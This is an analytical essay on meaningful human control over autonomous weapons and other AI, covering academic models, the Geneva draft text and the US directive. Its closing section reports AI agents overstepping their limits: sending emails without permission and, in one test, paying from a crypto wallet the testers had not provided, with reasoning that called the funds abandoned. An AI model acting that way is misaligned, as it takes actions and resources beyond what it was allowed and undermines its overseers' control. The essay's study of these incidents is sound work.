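Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, reject any single standard of control for all weapons, because an officer who knows how a weapon fails and what is in the area may still need different powers for different weapons. Against a salvo of rockets, it may be enough to be able to switch the defences off, but with a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town, the officer may have to choose every target. In their model, proposed in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) and expanded in 2021, people must always fill the same three roles, but the amount of control they need to do so varies.

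### Three roles

As a *fail-safe actor*, a person must prevent a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Amoroso and Tamburrini support this role with evidence from adversarial testing, in which researchers look for inputs that fool a program. In these tests, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes on average than soldiers do, a person might catch some of its mistakes.

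That works only if the person can see more than the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado could not. People can also make results worse, as the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment did when they overruled a system that was more accurate than they were.

As an *accountability attractor*, a person must have enough control for a court to convict them justly if the attack amounts to a war crime. International criminal law requires a mental element, such as intent or knowledge. A commander with too little control could plead that nobody could have foreseen the weapon's error, and its programmers that they had only a small part in the decision. Some scholars would instead make the state pay for all harm to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation repairs a harm, while a conviction condemns it as a crime, so neither can replace the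 other. Their requirement is that blaming the person would be fair, although the word "attractor" unfortunately suggests someone put there to take the blame.

As a *moral agency enactor*, a person must make the decisions that affect anyone's life, physical integrity or property. The 2021 version draws on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that even in war, killing people must be compatible with acknowledging them as persons. If a weapon chooses the target, nobody decides whether that person lives or dies. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. The comparison is weak because, unlike the lion, the robot is sent by people. But Sparrow's argument is hard to extend to property such as an unoccupied radar, which has no dignity. The model still generally requires as much control over a weapon that attacks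 unoccupied radars as over one that attacks soldiers.

### Five levels of control

The model has five levels of control, adapted from a list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does | Where the model allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | Everywhere |
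| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | Targets that planners chose earlier, and places without civilians |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort | Defence against incoming munitions |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the mission, then does nothing more | Almost nowhere |

By default, every weapon needs L1 or L2. A lower level of control is acceptable only if states have agreed on an exception, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would write as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where forces use it and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control required. The three roles determine which exceptions states should accept.

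Defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Because no person is the target, the moral agency role requires little. A supervisor who can stop the system acts as the fail-safe and can answer for leaving it on, so L4 is enough. In 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini added that the setting must be "sufficiently structured". The skies around Kuwait in 2003, with thousands of friendly flights and a handful of enemy missiles, would hardly have qualified. The default would then have required a person to select every target, and a missile might have landed before anyone did. The model doesn't resolve this dilemma, but states using it would have to decide in advance whether to risk hitting friendly aircraft or letting a missile through.

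When a weapon attacks preselected targets, people have already made the main decision, so L3 is enough, with an operator confirming before the strike that nothing relevant has changed. The operator can refuse if, for example, families have taken shelter in a military compound. Amoroso and Tamburrini are less demanding about a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks. They count this as L1, although the missiles divide the tanks among themselves and nobody confirms anything after launch. The most likely justification is that little can change in so short a flight. If so, the rule should mention flight time.

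The default applies in full to a weapon that seeks targets among civilians, and the need for the higher levels of human control is even greater if the weapon loiters, learns in the field or operates in a swarm. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy, can search for up to nine hours. An enemy could move a mobile radar next to a hospital in that time. If nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody can call off the strike, and the commander can claim not to have known about the move.

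Amoroso and Tamburrini also refuse to exempt the mode in which the Brimstone, a British missile that cannot loiter, searches a "kill box" for targets. An earlier version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance so that a person could select the target. This precedent shows that an air force can work within such a limit, at least where laser guidance is practical.

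### Too loose and too strict

Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach as an example of a standard that is too loose. Under this approach, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, even if the weapon then runs without supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this to some extent for targets that planners have located in advance, but not for targets of opportunity. A state still owes civilians a duty of care after launch, but its agents can no longer influence what happens.

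That objection is strong against a nine-hour search over a populated area. It is weaker against Wood's version of prior control if the commander sets the weapon to shut down before the information about the area goes out of date. During a ten-minute search of an empty valley, there is little time in which the state could have a duty to act but no power to do so.

Proposals at the other extreme would allow no autonomy in any weapon. These would prohibit Phalanx and Iron Dome, although less strict human control might resolve the concerns about them. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the compromise of requiring a supervisor with an override for every weapon. With faster offensive weapons, the supervisor would have to monitor decisions made at superhuman speed, and automation bias gets worse when a person's only job is to overrule choices the machine has already made.

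### Could a commander break the rule?

Under the default rule, a commander who launches a Harpy NG to search a contested town is in breach unless an agreed exception applies, however careful the planning was. The launch record would be enough to prove the breach. This is much firmer than requiring only "context-appropriate" control, as the draft text in Geneva does. Commanders could defend almost anything under that standard by describing the context favourably.

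The exceptions are easier to stretch. Suppose a crew sets a rocket shield to fire automatically 20 kilometres from a civilian airport and insists that the environment is "sufficiently structured". An investigator could not prove otherwise. States could fix this by writing a minimum distance from open air routes into the exception. The near-ban on L5 has the same weakness, because Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow full autonomy if limits on space and time were so strict that targeting decisions could be reliably traced to a person. Wood's commander, who confines an anti-tank weapon to one grid square for an hour, would say that those limits are strict enough.

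A strict default is also politically difficult, because navies could not lawfully leave a gun like Phalanx in automatic mode until other states had agreed to an exception, and one objecting state might block it. The ICRC's proposal avoids this problem by banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and by allowing the rest within limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that their default would also cover weapons that nobody thought to ban.

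A more serious problem is that the levels specify who chooses the target but not how well they choose. An officer who spends 20 seconds picking a name from a list suggested by software is working at L2, one of the two highest levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini foresaw this danger. They want weapons that present information understandably and explain why they propose a target, as well as training against automation bias. But they set no minimum for any of these, so the officer could comply with the default and still contribute almost nothing to the decision.

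### Kwik's steps for a commander

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik looked more closely at what a commander should do. He collected statements about human control that governments, campaigners and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021, sorted them into five elements, and arranged these in the order a commander would deal with them. The table applies the five elements to a Harpy.

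| Element | What it requires | Illustration with a Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Understanding the weapon, the setting and how each affects the other | Which radars match its library, what stands near them, and how the enemy might deceive it |
| Weaponeering | Deciding whether to use this weapon at all | Sending a piloted aircraft instead |
| Context control | Limiting the weapon's settings, area and time, and possibly keeping a live link | Two hours over a coastal strip, not nine hours over a city |
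| Predictability | Being able to foresee likely results | A reasoned estimate of what it will hit |
| Accountability | Being able to attribute a violation fairly | A record of what the commander knew and chose |

Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of the first three elements. The order matters, because commanders can't set sensible limits on a weapon they don't understand. Kwik also reports the view that a commander can make up for poor understanding with much tighter limits. Yet in 2021 he and Tom van Engers had argued that a weapon can't be used lawfully if its software is too opaque. Both claims can be true if the commander knows the worst the weapon could do. The commander may know this when an opaque weapon is used in an empty stretch of sea, but not when it is used in a town.

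Kwik argues that these steps also close the responsibility gap. Awareness and predictability supply the knowledge that fair blame requires, while the choice of weapon and its limits supply the causal link. This argument covers a commander who understood the danger and launched recklessly, but not one who took every step and met an error nobody could have foreseen. Kwik would presumably call that an accident, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want enough control to prevent such cases.

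The two accounts also differ on whether someone must always be able to intervene after launch through a live link. Kwik's sources disagreed about this, so he included the link but left open whether it is compulsory. His method could not settle the question because it looks for what existing proposals have in common. Amoroso and Tamburrini require that someone be able to approve or stop the attack for almost every weapon that selects its own targets.

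### Davidovic's question: what is the human for?

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argued that we must say what a human is for before deciding where to put one. If the purpose is safety, the decision should rest on evidence about errors, which may favour leaving people out of individual decisions. If it is responsibility, the assignment must be clear but may be arbitrary. If it is dignity, on most accounts a person must be the last link before a killing. Davidovic also lists democratic consent and trust in institutions as purposes, and notes that the appearance of control might be enough for trust. In a weapon, that would be the empty control that Article 36 set out to exclude.

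Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, called for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control, sorting human involvement by purpose, type and "target", meaning whatever a policy is supposed to govern. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, says the aim is to match choices such as where people are placed in the process and what information they receive to particular goals. Davidovic has since listed types of involvement including control, judgement, deliberation, and the preservation of human intentions or values.

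Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles correspond closely to safety, responsibility and dignity. But they require all three in every attack, and Davidovic's analysis shows how these purposes can conflict. Suppose a weapon that attacks soldiers hits the wrong person in 2 percent of attacks by itself, and in 3 percent when an operator must approve each one. Removing the operator would then be safer, but would sacrifice dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini give more weight to moral duties than to consequences, so they would presumably keep the operator, even though this would mean one more mistake in every hundred attacks. A taxonomy can't settle whether those extra mistakes are acceptable, but a government that used one would at least have to acknowledge them.

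### When software shortens the time to decide

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) address the weakness at L2 in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They extend the demand for meaningful human control to decision-support systems. They worry that events or superiors may leave the person who makes the formal decision too little time to make it properly.

Nuclear early warning is their example of *inherent* scarcity. A missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection would give leaders more of that time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it would. A system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a given alert is correct, the system may make errors that no human would, and its reasoning may be opaque. People would therefore have to check the alert, which could use up the time saved.

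Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive. The existing system reports it after five minutes, leaving leaders 20, while an AI system reports it after one, leaving 24. Leaders gain two minutes if the AI system's alerts take two minutes longer to check than the old ones, but lose two if they take six minutes longer. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate how much sooner the AI system would report a missile or how much longer its alerts would take to check, so they have shown that the benefit is uncertain but not that it is illusory.

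Amoroso and Tamburrini's case for checking alarms is stronger, because real attacks are rare. If a system raised one false alarm every ten years and a real attack came once in a thousand years, about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. A state that launched weapons in response to a false alarm might sincerely believe it was defending itself, and lawyers dispute whether such a mistake can justify the use of force.

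*Induced* scarcity comes from pressure within the armed forces. The example is the Israeli targeting software in Gaza, where one anonymous source told *+972 Magazine* that superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues add that such pressure works because officers may copy lenient superiors, and because officers can blame the software if they follow it but take the blame personally if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

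Amoroso and colleagues would require decision-makers to be in a position to check what the system has inferred, form a considered judgement of its advice, foresee the effects of acting on it, and reject it. They propose three measures:

1. Designers should build software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions and warns them when they may be relying on it too much.
2. Armed forces should specify who is responsible for what, from design to use.
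3. Training should teach scepticism about the software as well as how to operate it.

They would prefer to put these measures in a treaty, but would accept national military manuals as a second best.

Slowing people down makes sense in a targeting office but is much harder when a missile may be 20 minutes away. For early warning, a better rule might be that no AI alert can justify a launch unless a different kind of sensor confirms it. Leaders would still face a terrible decision with little time, but the rule would not depend on anyone working out the software's reasoning.

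In cases of induced scarcity, the requirement to be "in a position to" judge is too vague for an investigator to apply to one hurried officer. A ban on approval quotas and a duty to record what independent evidence supported each target would be easier to enforce. These rules would also place responsibility on the commander who set the pace, because a commander could break the ban before anyone approved a strike.

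## What governments have written: the Geneva text and the US directive

A ban on approval quotas would bind an officer's superiors only if their government adopted it. Governments have produced two main texts on human control over weapons. One is a draft, not yet legally binding, that an expert group in Geneva worked on from 2024 to 2026. The other is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which binds only the American armed forces.

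The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without settling whether that instrument would be a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept the elements in a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. He told a committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

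The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 shows how the clauses on human control fit together. Delegates rewrote some of them in 2026 and cut others.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December version defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day of the talks, the chair put two understandings of the revised definition on record, according to a United Nations transcript.

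Under the first, the definition depends on what a system *can* do, whatever its purpose or main function. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode. Manufacturers could not exempt a weapon from the rules by calling its automatic mode a secondary feature.

Under the second understanding, a weapon can fall outside the definition if people have chosen a "specific group of targets" beforehand. They must have picked out that group themselves, as they might a particular formation. Choosing a class of targets and leaving the weapon to find members of it is not enough. This is close to the US directive's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and it has the same difficulty when the formation scatters.

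The two understandings also do not fit together well. A SMArt 155 round has the same capabilities however a crew uses it, but it seems to fall outside the definition if the crew has already located the targets. The chair said only that the sentences should be read together.

### What the clauses on control require

The central clause of the December version makes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The clause specifies the purpose of that control but not how much is needed, and it is followed by five measures.

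| Measure in the December 2025 version | Kind of account | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Layered | Who assesses them, and whether for each target |
| Effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Temporal and causal | How tight the limits must be |
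| No significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself | Causal | Which changes are significant |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction | Temporal | Whether anyone must be able to intervene after launch |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" | Temporal | How large the perimeter may be |

Most of this is prior control. The "and/or" lets a timer replace a radio link, so Wood's anti-tank weapon could satisfy the draft. The draft also departs from Roff and Moyes's rule that each attack needs a new human order. It limits the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, which implies that there may be several.

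The clause on mission parameters comes closest to a causal account, because it protects the connection between what a commander decided and what the weapon does. If the tanks leave the grid square, the weapon may not redraw the boundary to follow them. Türkiye recorded its understanding that weapons may still act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect themselves, within parameters a human has authorised.

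In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari finds two readings of the chain-of-command clause. The clause could require a human either to answer for the legal assessment or to carry out all of it. Sari accepts only the first reading, because the second would make every autonomous weapon unlawful.

The December wording suggests a way around this. It calls for a human assessment particularly of the *effects* of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A commander can work out before launch what a weapon is likely to hit in a certain place, given how it chooses targets, without having seen each target. That would still be a human assessment, though less specific than the one Roff and Moyes demanded.

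Sari also considers what a weapon should do when a legal question arises after launch. It could return the decision to a person, which takes time, or decide for itself, but current systems cannot assess proportionality. Breaking off the attack is technically the easiest option, but the weapon would have to hold fire whenever the attack was expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or their property, so it would be much less useful near a town.

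The December version also had clauses on testing, training, understandable interfaces and automation bias. They gave the text a layered account of control that covered the people who build and test a weapon as well as those who use it. The final version removed the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It therefore gives less direct attention to the engineers who decide what a weapon does when its operator fails to answer, although legal reviews and testing may still catch a bad choice.

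The December text *prohibits* a few things, such as using weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but states only "should" take the five measures in the table. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version from November 2024 banned weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* asked for an explicit ban of this kind. Without one, a government can insist that its weapon complies with the law and treat the lack of human control as only a departure from good practice.

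### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

An earlier draft called on states to make a weapon's effects adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. The chair's December version omitted these four requirements. By June 2026 they were back, now applied to the weapon's critical functions, and they remained in the July draft, but the final text contains none of them.

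Few of the delegates who spoke in one session that week wanted to delete all four clauses. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico called them a foundation for meaningful human control, and Ukraine described the clause on predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense". Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify that clause with a word such as "adequately", which is reasonable because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

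The United Kingdom objected to "traceable". It pointed out that engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. The word does not usually mean tracing a weapon's actions back to an accountable person, so it differs from the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. The British delegation suggested referring only to explainability, but that reference was also removed. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say which of them asked for this cut.

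According to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This preserves part of the purpose of requiring predictability. More is lost for investigations after a strike. An army may know in advance that its weapon sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks, but still be unable to find out why it hit a particular bulldozer. Investigators would then struggle to tell whether the strike was a designer's fault, a commander's fault or an accident.

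### How "meaningful" gave way

The chair's drafts used other phrases for what campaigners had called meaningful human control since 2013. In July 2024 the phrase was "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treats as equivalent to the campaigners' phrase. A year later, in a United Nations (2025) working paper, a group of states noted "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the experts had settled on "control and human judgment".

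The consensus rule is the most likely reason that "meaningful" never returned. The United States had argued that "a focus on 'control' would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties, as Masoud Zamani reported for the Lieber Institute. American delegates also objected that phrases about human control were new terms that the law did not require and that states interpreted differently, according to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Campaigners had also used the phrase "meaningful human control" to define the weapons they wanted to ban, so a government that accepted it could appear to be accepting the ban.

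The phrase "context-appropriate" in the Geneva drafts allows for differences between weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's model does. But the drafts lack that model's strict default, so each government would decide for itself what its context requires.

The change of word order in September may also matter. In "human judgement and control", "human" can apply to both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it applies only to the second. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one, saying the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The phrase alone is less clear, and a government could argue that an automatic shutdown counts as the control and a commander's decision to launch counts as the judgement.

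### The American directive

The current directive dates from 25 January 2023, and Sari still cites that version in a 2026 paper on target selection. Its main rule, which concerns the weapon itself, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make it *possible* for the people who command and operate them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. A separate provision requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

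The directive has temporal, causal and layered elements:

- **Temporal.** A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input.
- **Causal.** Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts.
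- **Layered.** Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need.

The directive is firmer than the December draft on area and time because it specifies what the weapon must do when it cannot keep to the commander's intentions. It is strongest on design and development, a stage the final Geneva text no longer mentions. But the department that wrote the directive can change it without asking any other government.

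The meaning of "appropriate" is uncertain. The United States told the UN that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person. For those functions, the appropriate level could be very low, and the directive does not set a minimum.

### Do "control" and "judgment" mean the same?

Roff claims that the American phrase means essentially the same as meaningful human control. This claim follows from Roff's view of control as a set of processes and rules. On that view, the directive's tests, training and reviews are all forms of control, even if the Pentagon uses a different term for them.

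Two cases from earlier in the debate show that control and judgement are different. Article 36's operator, who fires whenever a light comes on, has limited control but exercises no judgement. The careful commander who learns of the repair crew after launch has exercised judgement but can no longer control what happens. A rule that required only one would not cover both failures, which is a good reason for the Geneva text to include both terms.

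The adjectives also differ. "Meaningful" implies that some amount of control is too little, even if nobody agrees how much, whereas an "appropriate" level could be none at all. Roff is right that a conscientious army could satisfy both phrases with the same procedures, but a less conscientious one would find "appropriate" easier to satisfy.

### A minimum or a maximum

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof saw advantages in keeping the phrase vague while states try to agree on rules for a technology that is still changing. But Crootof argued that any interpretation should preserve at least the protections that humanitarian law already provides. Human approval would then never excuse an indiscriminate attack, and states could still agree to demand more than existing law does.

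Some governments treat the same body of law as a maximum. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus in September on the understanding that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. It added that they do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. But in December 2025 the chair had moved the control clause from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. This suggests the clause was meant to add something to existing law.

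Sari would leave the phrase open if the experts could not agree on its details, because a careless definition could be worse than none. This makes sense for engineering details, such as how long a certain weapon may search. It is riskier for the question of whether control adds anything to existing law, because two governments could then endorse the same sentence while disagreeing about whether it creates a new duty.

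### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed adding two clauses.

The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC gives three reasons for the prohibition. It struggles to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police might also use these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. And armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify the weapons.

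A weapon that recognises only human shapes would attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, so the ICRC's argument applies even to trenches on a static front with no civilians nearby. The argument would be weaker against a weapon that could reliably recognise surrender, but the ICRC's concerns about policing and proliferation would remain.

The second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military *by nature*. This would rule out a civilian bus, for example, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but return to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. The ICRC points to the clause on "military objects" in the December version as an earlier form of this limit, which the July draft had dropped.

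This second limit helps when a target's status changes, but not when a sensor is wrong. Wood's anti-tank weapon could comply with it and still destroy a bulldozer it had mistaken for a tank, so the ICRC also needs the testing and predictability requirements that it urged states to keep. The two clauses also would not prevent autonomous weapons from killing people. A tank's crew may die in a permitted attack, because the weapon's target profile represents the tank rather than the people inside.

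### The decision of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, put off deciding whether the instrument that the expert group is to develop in 2027 and 2028 will be legally binding. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. In September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, about 55 percent of its membership. By the middle of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, using a looser test that included those open to negotiating a binding instrument as well as those that supported it. Austria had already warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle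 the outstanding issues.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and had said in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form and method of that control. Such a rule would be almost impossible to break, since the state using the weapon would also decide what the rule required. Reuters also listed Israel among the opponents.

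Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The new mandate is indeed for an instrument, whereas the previous one was only for the elements of one. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase the experts had left out.

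If the parties keep to consensus in 2028, a single government could again block a binding protocol. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines faced the same obstacle in this Convention in 1996 and negotiated their treaty outside it the following year. Russia has already said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

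## Applying the accounts to AI outside weapons

The Geneva talks concern only weapons, but researchers have also applied meaningful human control to cars, surgical robots, hiring and content moderation. Much of this work comes from Delft University of Technology, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the tracking and tracing conditions. Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires a link back to someone who understands the system. An engineer can't tell from these conditions what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a Delft group that includes van den Hoven, derive four more practical properties from them in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

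### Four properties

1. **A moral operating domain.** Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system *ought* to operate, and require the AI to stay within both limits. A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it on nails.
2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI need matching pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what.
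3. **Ability and authority.** People must be able and entitled to control the system to the extent that they are responsible for it.
4. **Explicit links.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know they are responsible for it. Working backwards from any outcome, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions that led to it.

The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires people to record their decisions. The table adapts the group's two examples to show how a system could lack each property.

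| Missing property | Automated car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operating domain | Nobody has decided how to weigh safety against journey time | Nobody has asked how much say applicants should have in how they present themselves |
| Compatible representations | The driver relies on the car while the car relies on the driver | The employer and the software measure "teamwork" differently |
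| Ability and authority | The warning comes too late for the driver to steer away | A manager signs off a shortlist without assessing anyone |
| Explicit links | Nobody can tell which design choice led to a crash | A score comes with no explanation of its relevance to the job |

The hiring software scores recorded video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual evaluations. The employer sets the pass mark. One of its reasons for buying the software was to make the workforce more diverse, but a model trained on existing staff may favour people who resemble them. The manager's power to reject names on the shortlist would not help much, because the people the software wrongly excluded are not on it.

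Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system completely lacking any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee it. They leave how much of each is enough to be decided case by case. Roff and Moyes left the same question open for their four elements. An engineer can therefore use the list to find a missing safeguard, but not to show that a system has enough of them.

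### A car that hands back control

The car in the group's example can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions. The driver need not hold the wheel but must watch the road throughout and take over when the car displays a message and sounds a loud alarm. The maker's advertising emphasises the car's autonomy, and the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention.

Suppose the alarm sounds three seconds before the car would hit a stationary lorry. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car is then about 83 metres away. A driver who needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and react would travel 222 metres in that time. The driver has full authority over the car, because the brakes and steering work, but almost no ability to use that authority in time.

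Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. By this rule, the driver bears little responsibility for the last three seconds. The driver may still be to blame for ignoring the instruction to watch the road. But the maker relied on drivers to pay constant attention, which people do badly when nothing is happening, and its advertising encouraged drivers not to.

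So nobody has enough control over the car in those three seconds. The maker had control earlier, when it could have designed the car to warn sooner, monitor the driver or stop safely by itself. An automatic stop would give the driver less influence over the outcome, but it would serve the driver's aim of arriving alive.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a way to divide these duties. It maps everyone who can influence an autonomous system, from the user and any remote supervisor to designers, the people who train users, regulators, and society at large. Its worked example is medical, but its requirements are general enough to apply to the car.

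The *driver* must know what the car can and cannot do, be able to act, and understand that others may hold them responsible for the result. The *maker* must set out clearly what the driver does and what the car does, provide a backup in case one of them fails, and correct the design when testing or use reveals a problem. The *regulator* sets and enforces conditions on design and use, and can oversee training. For the late alarm, a regulator could require a minimum warning time, and the maker would have to provide for drivers who do not respond. Calvert suggests a remote supervisor as one kind of backup, but this would not help if the supervisor relied on the same alarm and also had only three seconds to respond.

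Calvert also expects control to improve with use, as drivers gain experience and the car's AI learns from past events. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that drivers' skills may fade when the car does most of the driving, and that drivers may speed when they have steering assistance. Wood's objection to weapons that learn in the field also applies to cars that learn, since a car that changes its own behaviour may no longer do what its driver has learned to expect. A maker could reduce this problem by testing each change before release and telling drivers about it.

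### A doctor and a diagnosis

In medicine, people usually have more time. Calvert considers software that proposes diagnoses, which a physician must review and approve before treatment. The software alerts the physician when its confidence is low or it detects an anomaly. The rules must also specify whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible.

The alerts would miss some of the most dangerous errors. Calvert notes that software trained on one population may misdiagnose patients from groups underrepresented in its data. It may do so with high confidence, because its training did not capture that these patients differ. Suppose the software misreads 20 scans and reports low confidence on 12 of them. A physician who looks closely only at the flagged scans can catch at most those 12 errors.

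Having physicians read every scan independently could catch more errors, but would lose much of the time the software saves. It could also introduce new mistakes, since Calvert reports that such systems often do at least as well as physicians at complex analysis in fields such as radiology. If patients do better when the physician defers to the software, the physician's low causal share is not a reason to object. As a compromise, the hospital could have physicians read a random sample of scans before seeing the software's answer, and check whether the software's confident errors are concentrated in particular groups of patients.

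### An agent and a wallet

A general-purpose AI agent handles a much wider range of tasks than a car or diagnostic software. Its user connects it to email, a browser or a bank account, states a goal in ordinary language and lets it work out the steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made changes that left the machine unusable. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the AI company Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission.

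Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, draws on OpenAI's own report to describe an incident in one of the company's tests. On 26 June 2026, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a task that required a payment. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and paid from that. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the argument that the wallet's details were public, so the "funds could be stolen anytime", and the conclusion "We can deploy!" Later in its reasoning, it returned to whether this was ethical and described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

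This happened in a test, but a customer's agent could do the same thing with a saved card or a colleague's password. A different feature of the case matters under each of the main accounts of control.

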